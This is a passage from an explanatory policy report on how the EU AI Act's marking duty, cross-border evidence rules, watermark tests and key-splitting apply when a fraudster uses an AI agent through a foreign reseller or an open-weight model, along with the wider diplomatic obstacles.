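Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that Britain has no similar marking duty, so the reseller hasn't broken British law. The EU claims jurisdiction over any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also claims jurisdiction over a foreign company that doesn't sell in the EU if people use its system's output there.

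Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's guidelines limits the second ground by stating that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bind a foreign provider whose system isn't on the EU market. This limit doesn't help the reseller if it advertises to French and German companies. But if the reseller sells only in Latin America and forbids fraud in its terms, it has a good argument that it couldn't foresee the emails to Nantes. Authorities could still declare the emails themselves non-compliant, but that would do little for a victim who has already paid.

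Paragraph 13 sets a similar limit for operators abroad. They have to label a deepfake if they expect people in the EU to see it, and posting it on the open internet is enough to trigger this duty. They don't have to label one that reaches people there through channels they couldn't foresee or control. A Brazilian company would have to label a deepfake advertisement on its public website, but probably not one shown only at a private meeting and then leaked.

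These limits are fair to companies that never meant to do business in Europe, but they also help fraudsters, who can choose a reseller without EU customers.

The furniture maker can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which would handle the case because different companies provide the model and the agent. The authority can't use e-Evidence orders, since these are only for criminal cases. It would have to use its own powers to demand information, and a British company without an EU office could more easily ignore those demands. If the reseller falls under the rules and has a turnover of €4 million, the maximum fine is €120,000.

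The marking duty is only four months old, so enforcement has barely had time to begin. Faegre Drinker expects the strictness of early enforcement to depend on each national authority's approach.

### The same fraud with a Chinese open-weight model

Now suppose the man in Brazil downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer and runs it on servers he rents from a hosting company. He writes the agent's software himself and sends the same twelve emails.

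The emails won't carry a watermark unless the developer built one into the weights and it survived any later changes, or the man added one himself. The police could ask every AI company in the world for a watermark test and get no match. The Chinese developer has no logs of the fraud because the model never contacted its servers, so a French order to the developer would be useless even if the developer obeyed.

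The police can still look for the hosting company. The email headers may contain the address of a rented server, and cloud hosting clearly falls under the e-Evidence Regulation if the host serves enough EU customers. The host should have the customer's account and payment details, and perhaps a copy of the server's disk. It probably has no separate record of the prompts, and the man could delete the disk before an order arrives. A stolen payment card or a host outside the EU could prevent the police from tracing him any further.

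| Step | American model through a British reseller | Chinese open-weight model on rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Works if the police identify the companies before they delete their logs | Works for the host's account records, but there may be no logs of the agent's work |
| Test for a mark | Works with Claude at default settings; probably fails with GPT if the reseller left the mark off | Almost always fails |
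| Get account records | Possible, but may take requests to several countries | Fails with the developer; may work with the host |
| Fine somebody for the missing mark | Possible if the reseller does business in the EU | Fails with the developer; only the fraudster may have had the duty |

A developer that publishes only weights has no marking duty, and a host that only rents out computers isn't providing the agent. In the last row, the man built the agent, so the regulator could perhaps treat him as its provider, though it would be a little absurd to fine him for not marking his fraudulent emails.

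In some ways the second case is easier for the police. In the first case they have to go through the American developer and the British reseller, whereas in the second the hosting company's records may lead straight to the man. They could then solve the fraud without finding out which model wrote the emails. That may satisfy the furniture maker, but it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know which models people use for fraud.

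If the man had used the Chinese developer's own API instead, the developer would have logs in China. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without government approval, so France would need the Chinese government's help.

### Leverage over a company with no EU business

A fine has little effect if the regulator can't collect it. In 2022, France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting pictures of people in France. The next year the authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof that it had complied.

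A company won't pay more to stay in the EU than its business there is worth. Suppose a foreign company has a worldwide turnover of €100 million but makes only €1 million in the EU and owns nothing there. The maximum fine is €15 million, but the company could leave the EU and lose €1 million instead. The threat of a fine is much stronger against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have large European businesses to protect.

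Regulators can also act through other companies. EU product law lets them take a non-compliant product off the market and, in serious cases, have access to a website restricted. They can require any business that puts a Chinese model into a European product to mark the product's output. Business customers could also require marking in their contracts. These measures don't affect a fraudster who downloads the weights, but they would cover much of the ordinary use of Chinese models in Europe.

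### Common technical standards

Countries could agree on a common marking technology even if their laws differ. Companies already share some of this technology for images. OpenAI, for example, adds both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark to the pictures its models make. The coalition behind C2PA has submitted its standard to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose approval could make it more acceptable to governments reluctant to adopt a format designed mostly by American companies. ISO also works on standards for media authenticity with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency.

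This work wouldn't have helped the furniture maker, because C2PA needs a file to hold the metadata and the fraudster sent plain text. For agents, the IETF's work on signed web requests is more promising, although a fraudster still won't sign their requests. A website in France can check a signature from Brazil without any company sharing a secret or any government approving the check.

For text, a common standard could cover how the police submit a passage and how developers report the score, while each developer keeps its own watermark and key. If signatories of the EU's code connect their detectors through a common interface, developers in other countries could join later. Those developers would have to trust that a test request was genuine, and the police would have to trust the scores they reported.

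### Recognising one another's marks

Under mutual recognition, a company that followed one country's marking rules would automatically satisfy another's. The savings would give companies a reason to support marking. It could work for files, where China and the EU both require metadata. But Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board found that no single technique can currently meet all the Act's requirements. That is why the code generally calls for a watermark as well. China only encourages watermarks, so if the EU recognized China's rules, it would be accepting less than it asks of its own companies.

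Chinese law doesn't require a hidden mark in plain text, so an email would have no required mark for another country to recognise. Countries that recognise each other's marks would need a common test of how often each mark survives editing and how often its detector gives a false match.

### Splitting a key between countries

If police don't trust a foreign developer to test a text for its watermark honestly, a third party could hold a copy of the key. To limit the damage from a break-in, the developer can split the key among several organisations so that no single one has all of it.

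Shamir's secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, does this with a curve. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks two other numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

It then gives five institutions in different countries the values of *f* at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three of these values determine the curve and therefore the key. With the first three,

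*f*(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two institutions can't work out the key, because many curves with different starting values pass through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two points reveal nothing about the key.

Three institutions could then test the Nantes emails even if the developer or its government refused to help. Reassembling the key would expose it to whoever ran the test, but cryptographers know how to run a calculation on the separate shares, though more slowly. The developer would also have to prove that the key it divided was the one it used.

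This protects the police against a developer that refuses to run a test or lies about the result, but not against forged marks. The developer needs the whole key to mark its text, so a government that could force it to hand over the key could put the developer's mark on any text.

### Conditions on cloud and market access

Hosting companies are the best companies to regulate when people run open-weight models on rented machines. Governments could require them to verify customers' identities and keep account records for a fixed time. This rule would have helped in the second version of the Nantes case, where the host was the only company with useful records. It would also affect everyone who rents a server for an ordinary purpose, and criminals could avoid it by using hosts in countries without the rule or by running a model at home on a powerful enough computer.

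Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies like these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and capable. The chairs call this use a security risk that would take years to undo and want to bar the models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

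A ban on Chinese models would do little to help trace agents. Airbnb and DoorDash are easy to find, and they could watermark a Chinese model's text as easily as an American one's. The report's other proposal, to build up American open models, would leave the same problem, because a fraudster can also run an American open-weight model without a watermark. Requiring government suppliers to watermark their agents' text and sign the agents' web requests would help more, whichever country the model comes from.

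### Why governments might refuse

Governments use some AI agents in secret. If an intelligence service's agent breaks into a foreign network, a watermark in its messages or a signature on its requests could expose it. Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign it found in 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and other countries' intelligence services have the same reason to want unmarked tools. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its marking duty does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes. An international agreement would almost certainly contain similar exceptions, so the agents most capable of serious attacks might be unmarked.

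Governments also have good reason to distrust foreign keys. If French investigators found a Chinese developer's mark in a ransom note, they would have to consider whether somebody with the key had planted it. They might not want to ask the developer to test the note, because sending it would reveal what they had found to the developer and possibly to its government.

Similar worries apply between allies. Participants in DFRLab's meetings discussed whether the US might use Europe's dependence on American technology as leverage, perhaps by cutting off a service. Some thought this was unlikely to do lasting damage, since countries had lost access to the SWIFT payment network without the financial system collapsing. Others thought the dispute over police data showed that the risk was already real. If European police relied on detectors in California, they could lose access to those too. American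 officials have also attacked European online safety rules as censorship, so they may not want to help enforce a European marking rule against American companies.

A worldwide treaty therefore looks unlikely for now. DFRLab found that people working on these issues are mostly pursuing limited agreements between pairs of countries. Two countries could start modestly by agreeing to run watermark tests for each other's police. A test discloses no customer data, so it avoids the conflict with American law that holds up requests for logs. Either country could also refuse a test that seemed aimed at a journalist or a political opponent.
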